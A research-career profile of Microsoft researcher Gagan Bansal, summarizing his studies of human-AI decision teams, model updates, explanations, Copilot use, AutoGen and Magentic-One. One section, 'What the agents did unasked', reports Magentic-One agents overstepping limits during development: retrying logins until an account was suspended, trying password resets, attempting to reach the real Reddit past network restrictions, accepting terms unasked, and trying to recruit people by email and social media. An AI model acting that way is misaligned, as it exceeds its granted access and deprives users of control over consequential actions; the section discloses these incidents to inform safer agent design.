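# Gagan Bansal: a research career from human-AI teams to AI agents

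## Education and the first studies of human-AI teams (2011–2019)

Gagan Bansal is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research who studies how people work with AI systems and builds such systems. He is best known for AutoGen, an open-source framework for programs in which several AI agents exchange messages to finish a task. These agents are language models that take actions with tools, such as a browser or a code runner. Microsoft Research lists him as one of AutoGen's technical leads from 2023 and as a co-leader of the Magentic projects that followed. In graduate school, he studied a simpler arrangement, in which an AI system gives advice and a person decides.

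According to his CV, Bansal was an undergraduate at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi from 2011 to 2015. He wrote his thesis on summarizing many documents at once, under the computer scientist Mausam, and was the third of four authors on a 2014 conference paper about a related method. He spent the summer of 2014 as a research intern with Daniel Weld at the University of Washington in Seattle, and returned in 2015 to start a doctorate under Weld. In the summers of 2018 and 2019 he was an intern at Microsoft Research in Redmond, where Besmira Nushi, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz mentored him.

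He finished the doctorate in 2021. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, he credits Weld with teaching him the basics of research, including how to choose a problem, criticize the literature and design an experiment. Nushi advised him on both details and direction during the internships and for the rest of graduate school. Kamar taught him the value of presenting an argument clearly, and he calls Horvitz "a consistent source of energy and confidence". He also writes that the internships introduced him to human-AI interaction and that three of the thesis's four research chapters began there. Those chapters cover mental models (Chapter 3), updates to AI systems (Chapter 4) and training an AI for teamwork (Chapter 5).

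### Two papers with Weld

Before the first of those summers, Bansal and Weld had published on the mistakes of classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, so a low confidence warns the user that the answer may be wrong. An "unknown unknown" is an input on which the classifier is wrong but highly confident. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), including Kamar and Horvitz, had described the first algorithm for finding such errors in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. The algorithm groups inputs by their similarity and by the classifier's confidence, then divides a limited number of checks between new groups and groups where it has already found errors.

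Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that the algorithm earns one point for every error it finds, even one nearly identical to the last. When they trained a cat-and-dog classifier on photographs that included no black cats, the older approach kept finding similar pictures, mostly tabbies near a cage. Their replacement scores a set of errors by how much of the test data lies close to at least one of them, with more weight where the classifier is more confident, so a second tabby near a cage adds little. Because the score has diminishing returns, it suits a greedy search, which always checks the input with the highest expected gain. On four datasets, this search scored 24 to 46 percent higher than the older method, though Bansal and Weld acknowledge that part of the margin comes from the choice of score, which the older method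 was not designed to maximize. On average, their search reached 60.9 percent of the score achieved by a greedy search that knew every error in advance.

In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), Weld and Bansal surveyed ways to make AI systems understandable. They defined a model as intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in one feature of the input, such as a patient's age, will change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. Their main example, from earlier work by Caruana and colleagues, is a model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of dying and had learned that asthma lowers it. Asthma patients in the data had probably survived more often because they received fast, aggressive treatment, so a hospital that relied on the model would have underestimated the danger to asthma patients without such care. Because the model displayed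 each feature's contribution separately, a doctor could spot the problem and set the asthma term to zero. For models too complex to inspect in this way, Weld and Bansal recommended interactive explanations that let the user ask follow-up questions.

### The doctor and the predictor

Both papers concern what a person can learn about a model's mistakes. The 2019 studies examine how useful that knowledge is when the person has to act on the model's advice.

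The running example in these studies is a hospital that uses a classifier to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. For each patient, the classifier recommends for or against an expensive special outpatient program, and a doctor makes the final decision. In this setup, called AI-advised decision making, the doctor and the classifier form a human-AI team, which is judged by its joint result.

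Suppose the predictor errs only on young patients with low blood pressure. The line around those patients is its error boundary, while its decision boundary separates the patients it predicts will return from the rest. Nobody shows the doctor the error boundary, so she relies on a mental model, her idea from experience of when the predictor is right and when it errs. If she has noticed that it fails on young patients but not that the failures depend on low blood pressure, she will override good advice on young patients with high blood pressure. If she has noticed too few of the failures, she will accept bad advice on the others. The doctor and the predictor may also have different information. For example, the doctor may know that a patient skips medication, while the predictor may have the latest trends in the patient's physiological state.

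Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A team that does this often enough can reach complementary performance, which means it is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. If the doctor alone would decide 75 of 100 cases correctly and the predictor alone 80, the team has to get more than 80 right. Otherwise, letting the predictor decide alone would be at least as accurate.

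### Learning when Marvin is wrong

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with a web game, because a study in a real hospital would not separate a doctor's understanding of the predictor from her knowledge of medicine. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, to inspect objects on an imaginary assembly line. A simulated adviser named Marvin labels each object as defective or not. The player either accepts Marvin's label or presses a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer, and then sees the result and the payoff. The game randomly generates the rule for what counts as defective, so players cannot become good at the task itself and can only learn where Marvin fails.

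| Player's choice | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

The lopsided payoffs imitate a high-stakes decision. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting earns 4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents on average, so accepting makes money only on objects where Marvin is right more than 80 percent of the time. In the companion study of updates, which used the same payoffs, Marvin's initial accuracy was exactly 80 percent. A player who accepted everything could therefore expect to earn nothing, the same as a player who computed everything. A player who knew the error boundary perfectly would accept 80 objects in 100, compute the other 20, and earn $3.20, all of it because of an accurate mental model of Marvin's errors.

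Players did learn, and Bansal and colleagues trace one player's progress. Marvin was failing on small circles. The player first learned to override small red circles, kept losing money on small blue ones, learned those separately, slipped again on a red one, and only then treated all small circles alike. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45 of 100. Research on this kind of gradual learning is still fairly rare. According to *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), the field has typically treated decision-makers as static recipients of AI recommendations.

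The experimenters then varied the number of visible features and the error boundary, which they wrote as a logical rule. "Red and square" is a rule with one clause, and "red and square, or small and circle" has two. Teams earned more when Marvin's errors followed a rule with one clause. They generally earned less as the number of visible features rose from two to seven, since there were more places to look for the pattern. By the paper's definition, a rule is more complex if it has more clauses or more conditions within a clause, yet for a given number of features, scores went up as clauses gained conditions. The paper's explanation is that the errors become more specific. That seems plausible, but it means that the evidence for simple error boundaries is only evidence for fewer clauses.

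Randomness in Marvin's errors hurt players' decisions the most. In the condition without randomness, Marvin failed on every object that fit the rule and on no others. When he failed on only 85 or 70 percent of the objects that fit, and never on others, the share of players making the best choice still rose over the rounds, though players found it harder to trust him as the errors became noisier. When he failed on 85 percent of the objects that fit and 15 percent of those that didn't, the share of best choices stayed close to half for the whole game. The payoffs may have contributed, because Marvin was now right on only 85 percent of the objects outside the rule, barely above break-even. Accepting his answer on one of these objects earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the condition without randomness. The design does not separate the effect of the harder pattern from that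 of the smaller reward for learning it.

Two models with the same accuracy can therefore produce different team results. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choosing between equally accurate models pick the one with more predictable errors, and add that it may sometimes be worth giving up a little accuracy for predictability. Few researchers seem to have compared different patterns of AI errors since then, as *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes little prior research on the subject.

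### When a better model makes a worse team

A person needs many rounds to build a mental model of an AI, and an update to the AI can suddenly make that model wrong. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* examines this problem. The same six authors, with Bansal first, had published it at the AAAI conference earlier in 2019, and Bansal later made it the fourth chapter of his thesis. In its example, a doctor has worked for a year with a readmission predictor that is 95 percent accurate, and has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is 98 percent accurate but errs on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so she keeps trusting the predictor and makes wrong decisions that she would not have made before.

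The paper borrows a term from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. The compatibility score of a new model is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both models get right) ÷ (cases the old model gets right)

Suppose an old model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and a new one is right on 85, including only 72 of those 80. The new model has fixed 13 old errors and introduced 8 new ones, and its compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.9. Suppose also that the user has Marvin's payoffs and had learned exactly when the old model was wrong. Before the update, she accepted its answers in 80 cases and earned 320 cents. If she keeps accepting the AI's answers in the same cases, she now earns 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents, half as much as before, even though the AI is five percentage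 points more accurate.

Being more cautious overall would not help her. The new model is right in 90 percent of the 80 cases she trusts, which is above break-even, so accepting them all still beats computing them all. She has to learn which 8 it now gets wrong. If she relearns the whole boundary, she can reach 340 cents, more than before the update, and the loss is temporary. A perfectly compatible update would have kept all 80 successes and added 5 more, so she would have stayed at 320 cents from the first day and could have reached 340 as she learned.

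To see whether real players behave like this, the researchers ran the game for 150 rounds and raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent at round 75. One group kept the same error boundary. For a second group, the boundary shrank without new errors, for instance from blue squares to small blue squares. The third group's update introduced errors on objects where Marvin had been reliable. Compatible updates raised the team's score. With the incompatible update, scores dropped while players relearned the boundary, and the researchers estimated that the team did worse than it would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. No group played all 150 rounds without an update, so they extrapolated that baseline from earlier games, assuming players had stopped improving by round 75.

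The researchers also had players describe in writing when they thought Marvin was wrong, and graded the answers without looking at the scores. Players with a correct description earned the most, followed by those with a partly correct one. This fits the theory, though an attentive player might well write a better description and earn more anyway.

It is hard to say how far these results carry over to a clinic. A doctor who overrides a predictor has no button that returns the right answer, and she may wait weeks to learn whether the patient came back, while a player learns at once. Her own expertise, which the game removes on purpose, would normally help her catch a bad recommendation. The samples are also small. Each condition began with 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were clicking at random, which left about 19. Some of those dropped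 may have been honest players who never worked out Marvin's errors, in which case the published curves overstate people's ability to learn. The game gives good evidence that people build a model of the AI's errors and that a change in those errors hurts them, but very little evidence about the size of the effect elsewhere. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) offers some support from a different setting. In its three-member human-AI teams, incompatible mental models degraded the joint work, although the mismatch was between teammates and not between two versions of one AI.

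The remedy in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* is a change to training. A developer normally trains a classifier by minimizing a loss, L, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. Nothing in L refers to the previous model. The paper adds a second term, called dissonance:

new loss = L + λ × D

Here D equals L on examples that the old model got right and zero on all others. A mistake on an example the old model got right therefore adds 1 + λ times as much to the loss as the same mistake elsewhere. With λ at zero this is ordinary training, and a larger λ pushes the new model harder to get those examples right. The researchers also tried two versions of D that push the new model to match the old one's probabilities. Both did worse because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable.

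They first checked whether ordinary training has a problem that needs fixing. On three sets of real records, they trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing scores 0.5).

| Task | Type of model | AUC, old | AUC, new | Compatibility |
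|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat offending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Repeat offending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The new model performed better every time, but it also got wrong at least 24 percent of the cases the old model had gotten right, and 60 percent in the worst case. These were drastic updates, with twenty-five times as much training data, and routine retraining may well break less. With the dissonance term, developers could raise λ to trade predictive performance for compatibility, and the first gains in compatibility generally required only a small loss of performance. No doctor, judge or loan officer took advice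 from these models, so the evidence that a higher compatibility score makes a better team still comes from the game with Marvin.

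## Explanations, team performance and the doctoral thesis (2020–2021)

In the games with Marvin, players had to discover the adviser's weak spots by trial and error. An AI system can explain each recommendation, for instance by highlighting the words that led it to classify a review as positive. Many researchers expected explanations to help people tell good advice from bad. In several experiments, people who received advice with explanations decided more accurately than people working alone, which seemed to confirm this.

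In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a flaw in this evidence. In almost every experiment they reviewed, the AI alone did better than the team. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone classified 51.1 percent correctly, people with the AI's help 74.6 percent, and the AI alone 87.0 percent. In another, on predicting income, the figures were 65, 73 and 75 percent. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, they can also improve their results by following it blindly, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether explanations help people catch its errors.

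### A test the team could win

Bansal and Tongshuang Wu, the first two of eight authors, contributed equally. The team recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In pilot studies, people working without AI scored 87 percent on beer reviews, 85 percent on book reviews and 67 percent on the LSAT. The researchers chose questions on which the AI scored about the same: 84 percent on both sets of reviews and 65 percent on the LSAT. Each participant judged 50 reviews or answered 20 LSAT questions. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus only above 90 percent accuracy, so they could not earn it by copying the AI.

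One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. "Explain-Top-1" justified only the recommended answer. "Explain-Top-2" also justified the second most likely answer, for example by highlighting the negative words in a review that the AI classified as positive. Adaptive explanation, which the researchers proposed, used Explain-Top-2 when the AI's confidence was below its median and Explain-Top-1 otherwise. This threshold was sensible because seven of the AI's eight errors on each set of reviews fell in the less confident half.

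Pilot participants found some of the AI's explanations confusing, so one group of review readers received adaptive explanations with highlights chosen by a researcher. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, using a test-preparation book for help, because they found no automated method that produced reasonable ones.

### Better teams, but no help from explanations

On beer reviews, people alone were 82 percent accurate and the AI alone 84 percent, while people who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent. Teams showed this complementary performance on all three tasks and in every team condition. With the confidence score alone, the relative gain in accuracy over unassisted people was 2.2 percent on book reviews and 20.1 percent on the LSAT.

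Explanations did not add to this. On beer reviews, the Explain-Top-1 group scored 88 percent, against 89 percent for the group with only the confidence score. No kind of explanation, even one written by a researcher, significantly beat the confidence score on any task. Each condition had about 100 people. For the beer comparison, the published averages and spreads imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 2.5 points worse to half a point better with explanations, so the experiment is unlikely to have missed a large benefit there.

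The averages hide two opposite effects. When the AI was right, Explain-Top-1 made people more accurate. When the AI was wrong, the same explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and the LSAT, because they accepted more of its bad advice, though accuracy on book reviews rose by 5 percent. So the explanations mostly persuaded people to follow the AI rather than helping them judge when to rely on it. Adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their final decisions were no better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that doubting the AI does little to help people who can't find the right answer themselves, and that people still had to catch the errors it made with high confidence, which Bansal had called "unknown unknowns" in earlier work with Weld.

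Participants' opinions of the AI were a poor indicator of whether explanations helped them make better decisions. On beer reviews, 70 percent of those shown adaptive explanations written by researchers found the AI useful, compared with 57 percent of those shown only a confidence score, but the explanations did not significantly improve their decisions.

On his home page, Bansal summarizes the paper by writing that explanations improve decisions only "when humans have enough expertise to disagree with the model". The study did not test this. All the participants were crowd workers doing tasks that need no special training, and the paper lists user expertise among the factors it did not explore. The claim may well be true, and it fits the book reviews, where most people could recognize most of the AI's mistakes unaided. But it implies that explanations help when people have enough expertise,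 and the experiment found no significant improvement from explanations under any condition.

### How confident is confident enough?

Of the participants who mentioned using the AI's confidence score, 27 percent described a cutoff, usually between 80 and 100 percent, below which they distrusted the AI. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) derived where a rational user should put that cutoff and then tried to train an AI for such a user. Bansal was the first author, and the paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021.

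The user either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case herself. Solving costs λ in time and effort, a correct decision earns 1, and a mistake costs β:

| Choice | Decision is correct | Decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let p be the AI's confidence, which the user takes as the true chance that it is right, and let a be her own accuracy. The average payoffs are:

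accept: p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β

solve: a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when the confidence p is at least a − λ/(1 + β). For a person who is always right (a = 1), with a deduction of λ = 0.5 for solving and a penalty of β = 1 for a mistake, the threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. At that confidence, accepting earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average, and solving earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

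The user ignores the AI when its confidence is below the threshold, so its accuracy on those cases doesn't help the team. Suppose one model is certain and correct on 40 cases out of 100 and 70 percent confident on the other 60. It gets 42 of those 60 right, so its accuracy is 82 percent. The user accepts its answers on the first 40 cases and solves the other 60 alone, earning 40 + 30 = 70. A second model is certain and correct on 60 cases and guesses on the other 40, getting 20 right. Its accuracy is 80 percent, but the user earns 60 + 20 = 80.

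The usual training loss accounts for none of this, so Bansal and colleagues replaced it with expected team utility, calculated from the model's predicted probabilities. They tested the method on two artificial datasets and four sets of real records, using a linear classifier and a small neural network on each. They also measured empirical utility, the payoff the simulated team would actually receive. The table gives the linear classifier's results on the real records before and after the change in loss, assuming the person is always right.

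| Task | Accuracy | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Credit risk (German) | 0.754 → 0.739 | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Repeat offending | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Death in hospital | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

Expected utility rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, but empirical utility fell in 9, including all 8 on real records. The paper describes this as a known kind of mismatch between what a model optimizes and how people evaluate it. The mismatch persisted when the researchers searched exhaustively through linear classifiers with two features, so poor optimization was not the whole explanation.

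The formula seems to be part of the problem. It scores each accepted answer by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Suppose the model is 80 percent confident on 100 cases and right on 80 of them. By accepting its answers, the team earns 80 − 20 = 60, or 0.6 per case, which is better than having the user solve them. But the formula gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 for each correct answer and 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 for each wrong one, an average of 0.36, which is worse than having the user solve them. Moderately confident advice therefore looks harmful even when it helps, and training pushes the model either toward extreme confidence or below the threshold, where the user ignores it.

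That would account for the FICO result. The retrained model became uncertain about everything, leaving the person to earn 0.5 by solving every case. The paper takes this to suggest that AI advice may not be worth deploying in such a domain, but the original model had been helping, as measured by the payoffs actually collected.

The argument about wasted accuracy still holds, but the evidence for a practical gain is thin. When the exhaustive search maximized empirical utility directly, it beat ordinary training by 0.007 on repeat offending and 0.005 on hospital deaths, and did slightly worse on both credit datasets. The experiments used only a simulated user that always trusts a confident AI, and the paper warns that this policy can be dangerous in real use.

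### The three maxims

Bansal organized his 2021 thesis around three maxims for AI that advises people:

1. Help users understand when to trust its recommendations.
2. Preserve the user's mental model of when it is trustworthy.
3. Train it for the performance of the team.

The explanations study and the work on error boundaries support the first claim, the study of updates supports the second, and the team-utility paper supports the third. Only the first two claims rest on experiments with people, so the evidence is uneven. Weld chaired the reading committee, which also included Jamie Morgenstern and Besmira Nushi, and the acknowledgements list Linda Boyle as another committee member.

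The last chapter proposes two directions for future research. One is explanatory dialogue, which develops the interactive explanations that Weld and Bansal had recommended in 2018. In the thesis's example, a user wants to know what one unit in a bird-recognition network detects. She looks at the photographs that activate it most and guesses that it detects legs. She then asks which parts of a photograph matter, requests an altered image that would activate the unit even more, and asks about upside-down birds. In an initial check, the model did fail on those. Bansal planned to test whether such dialogues help people find errors better than fixed explanations or confidence scores do, and whether the benefit justifies the extra time.

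The other proposal is to let users correct a system's reasoning. Bansal's example is a program that recommends scientific papers and explains its choices by pointing to single words and pairs of words. A researcher who wants theoretical papers can't express that preference in those terms, because it may depend on whether a paper contains theorems and proofs. Bansal tentatively suggests that the system learn the missing concept from a few examples and then use it in its recommendations. The thesis presents both ideas as plans and ongoing work, without results from users.

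### Later evidence on complementary performance

The explanations study found complementary performance in every team condition, but its questions were chosen to make that possible. Complementary performance has been less common elsewhere. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most promising where people working alone outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involved creating content. Neither explanations nor confidence displays reliably produced complementary performance. This agrees with the 2021 finding on explanations, but it also suggests that a confidence score will not usually help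 a team as it did on the beer reviews.

These experiments predate current AI systems, and a later medical study had a favorable result. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI models alone, because the two made different errors. However, the study pooled separate diagnoses instead of giving one doctor advice, which avoids the risk that an explanation will lead a doctor to abandon a correct answer.

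Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, tried to define mathematically how different the errors must be. Under their assumptions, a rule that combines two answers using each partner's confidence can beat the better partner only if the correlation between the partners' errors is below a threshold. For two equally accurate partners who do little better than chance on yes-or-no questions, the threshold roughly equals their accuracy. On image-recognition data, pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, and pairs above it showed no significant gain. This fits the 2021 study, in which the AI's errors overlapped most with people's on the book reviews and the benefit there was small. The exact threshold is less certain, because Guo and colleagues write that near-perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors, while their simple formula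 implies the reverse. Their result also doesn't cover discussions in which the partners reach an answer that neither had at the start.

Whether complementary performance is the right goal is a separate question. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, trace much of the interest in it to the 2021 explanations study and argue against using it as a gold standard. They object that:

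- the concept lacks a clear theoretical basis;
- nobody can measure it until the right answers are known, which is too late to guide a decision;
- two poor performers can achieve it by being slightly less poor together, and a good average can hide failures on particular groups of people;
- it ignores the size of the gain and what the gain cost.

They would keep complementary performance as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. It can't be a requirement, because no team can outperform a perfect AI. The team-utility paper had already counted human effort and mistakes against a team, which partly answers the objection about time and effort. The explanations study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a gain of five points over the AI alone on beer reviews was worth about 17 seconds of a person's time per review.

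## Microsoft Research: from coding assistants to AutoGen and Magentic-UI (2022–mid-2025)

Bansal joined Microsoft Research as a Senior Researcher in January 2022. One of his early projects there examined the time people spend checking an AI system's output, which had not been part of the explanations study.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied what programmers do while using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code whenever they pause. Copilot's logs record whether a programmer accepts a suggestion or types something else, but not what the programmer does in between. The researchers recruited 21 people at Microsoft, 11 of whom had never used Copilot, and gave each one a coding task of up to 20 minutes. Right afterwards, the programmers watched a recording of their session and labeled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, checking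 a suggestion, or wording a comment to get a better suggestion. The first author, Hussein Mozannar, was a doctoral student at MIT whom Bansal mentored as an intern in the summer of 2022.

On average, programmers spent 22.4 percent of the session checking suggestions and 14.1 percent writing new code. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3 percent, and everything specific to Copilot, including waiting for it, took 51.5 percent. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it. They later edited 53 percent of these suggestions, compared with 18 percent of those they had checked first. Counting the later checks raised the average checking time for the postponed suggestions from about 3 seconds to 15. A high acceptance rate can therefore overstate how useful a coding assistant is, and Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the suggestions that are still in the code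 some minutes later.

On his home page, Bansal summarizes the main finding as "programmers spend more time verifying suggestions than writing code". This is true on average, but verifying was the largest category for only 6 of the 21 participants, and the writing figure excludes time spent editing their own code. The study had no group working without Copilot, so it can't show whether the checking was worth it. Seventeen participants believed they had finished faster with Copilot. Mozannar and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including one by GitHub with 95 programmers that found Copilot cut completion time by 55.8 percent and another with 24 that found no significant difference. The paper received an honorable mention at the CHI conference in 2024.

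### AutoGen

Copilot only proposed code, which the programmer then had to run. AutoGen, which Microsoft released as open-source software in 2023, lets language models write programs, run them and react to the results. In *AutoGen*, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) describe the software as a way to build applications from conversations between agents. Each agent can use a language model, tools, human input, or a mixture of these.

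Suppose a user wants the average price in a sales spreadsheet. The request goes to an assistant agent, which uses a language model to write a short Python program and sends it to a "user proxy", the agent that stands in for the person. The proxy gives the user a chance to comment, for instance by asking to leave out refunds. If the user types nothing, the proxy runs the program and sends back the output. Suppose the program fails because it looks for a column called "price" when the column is actually called "amount". The assistant reads the error message and sends a corrected program, which the proxy runs to get the average and send it back. The assistant then reports the answer along with an agreed word that ends the conversation.

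By default, each agent in this exchange replies automatically to the messages it receives until a stopping condition is met, with no central controller directing them. Developers can shape the conversation in plain language, by instructing the assistant to fix its errors, or in Python, by capping the number of automatic replies. For larger groups, AutoGen includes a manager that picks the next speaker and passes that speaker's message to the others.

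The developer also sets how often the proxy consults the person. In Bansal's hospital example, a doctor had to decide before any patient entered the special program. In AutoGen, a person can approve every step or none, and not replying can count as permission to run the code.

Wu and colleagues tested a pair of ready-made agents on 120 hard problems from a standard mathematics benchmark. The pair did better than GPT-4 alone and better than ChatGPT with its code-running tool. The second comparison is more informative because GPT-4 alone could not run programs.

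Qingyun Wu, then at Pennsylvania State University, is the first of the paper's 14 authors, Bansal is the second, and Chi Wang of Microsoft Research is the corresponding author. This is consistent with Bansal's description of himself as a "co-creator". The paper won the best-paper award at the LLM Agents Workshop at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Bansal's CV and Microsoft Research both credit the award to an ICLR workshop, but his home page mistakenly credits it to COLM, a conference on language modeling that published the paper later that year.

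The team redesigned AutoGen in version 0.4, released in January 2025, in response to users' feedback. According to Microsoft Research's *News & features* page, they wanted to improve code quality, robustness and scale, and the new architecture is asynchronous and event-driven. An agent acts when it receives a message or another event, and other agents can keep working in the meantime. The team also split the software into layers, so developers can change one part without rebuilding the rest.

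AutoGen moved from research to a product team in mid-2025, and Microsoft Research now describes it as the backbone of the company's official Agent Framework. In *What's new in Microsoft Agent Framework*, Taylor (2026) describes additions for Python and .NET developers as of September 2026. These let applications show users an agent's progress and ask them to approve its actions, let agents keep memories between conversations, and let workflows resume after an interruption.

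### Magentic-One

While AutoGen gives developers parts to build with, Magentic-One is a finished team of agents for tasks on the web and in files. Microsoft Research released it in November 2024, with Bansal as one of four research leads alongside Adam Fourney, Mozannar and Cheng Tan. The researchers built it on version 0.4 of AutoGen before that version's official release.

A lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs four others: WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads files, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The Orchestrator starts a task ledger of the facts it has, those to look up, those to work out, and some educated guesses, then adds a plan. The plan might have WebSurfer collect the cities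 and their coordinates, and Coder write a program to compare them.

Before each step, the Orchestrator fills in a second record, the progress ledger, by answering five questions:

1. Is the task complete?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What should that agent do?

A counter goes up whenever the team loops or stalls. Once it passes two, the Orchestrator analyzes what went wrong, revises the task ledger and the plan, and has all the agents clear their working memory and start again. This lets the team recover from a small error without abandoning the plan, while preventing it from following a bad plan indefinitely.

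The table compares Magentic-One with the best other system on three benchmarks in October 2024. GAIA and AssistantBench contain questions that require research with tools, and WebArena contains tasks on simulated websites. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Magentic-One | Best other system | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 38.0 | 40.5 | 92.0 |
| AssistantBench | 27.7 | 26.4 | not reported |
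| WebArena | 32.8 | 57.1 | 78.2 |

Fourney and colleagues call these results "statistically competitive" with the best systems. That is fair for the first two benchmarks, where the differences are well within the margin of error, but two systems did significantly better on WebArena. Bansal calls Magentic-One "state-of-the-art on GAIA and WebArena" on his home page, but it did not have the top score on either.

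These scores are out of date. By July 2025, the best GAIA result had doubled to 80 percent, while the best AssistantBench result had barely moved, to 28.3 percent, according to a comparison in *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Even those figures are too old to show how well current agents perform.

The team also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Replacing the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose the next speaker cut performance on GAIA by 31 percent, and removing any one of the other agents cut it by 21 to 39 percent. These results are good evidence for the planning and record-keeping, but weaker evidence for dividing the work among several agents, because removing FileSurfer also removes the ability to open files. Comparing the system with a single agent that had all the same tools would have tested the division of work more directly,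 but Fourney and colleagues leave that to future research. They acknowledge that a task could cost several dollars and take tens of minutes.

### What the agents did unasked

During development, a configuration error kept the agents from logging in to one of WebArena's simulated websites. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset the password. Other agents noticed that a simulated forum was not Reddit and tried to visit the real one, but the team's network restrictions stopped them. Agents accepted cookie notices and terms of service without consulting anyone. In a few cases they tried to recruit people to help by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors and, once, drafting a freedom of information request to a government body.

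All the attempts to recruit people failed, either because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or tools or because a human observer stopped them. The agents were pursuing the task they had been given, without any interference from an attacker, but by means the user would probably have refused. Fourney and colleagues recommend giving agents as little access as a task allows and watching them closely. They also recommend that agents recognize actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and check with a person before taking them.

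In *Concrete Problems for Developing Human-Centered Agents*, a 2025 talk to a University of Washington seminar, Bansal listed three problems from his experience with AutoGen: getting agents to finish long tasks reliably, keeping common ground between people and agents, and auditing what agents have done. Common ground, meaning what both sides know and take for granted, had already been the subject of a longer paper.

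### Twelve communication challenges

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, divide the problem by who needs to tell whom what. Bansal, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Daniel Weld contributed equally, and Eric Horvitz was among the other five authors. They identify twelve challenges:

- An agent has to convey what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has had, and whether it achieved the goal.
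- A user has to convey what the agent should achieve, which preferences it should respect, and what it should do differently next time.
- Communication in both directions depends on how the agent helps the user verify its behavior, how it conveys consistent behavior, how much detail it gives, and which past interactions it takes into account.

The doctor in Bansal's earlier work needed to know when a predictor was likely to be wrong. Someone who delegates a task to an agent needs to know this too, along with what the agent did and whether it knows their preferences. If Magentic-One locks an account while finding the right answer, the user can't tell from the answer. A person who asks for a restaurant may not think to mention being vegetarian, and the agent may not ask. The challenges also conflict, since a full list of the agent's clicks helps with verification but few people will read it.

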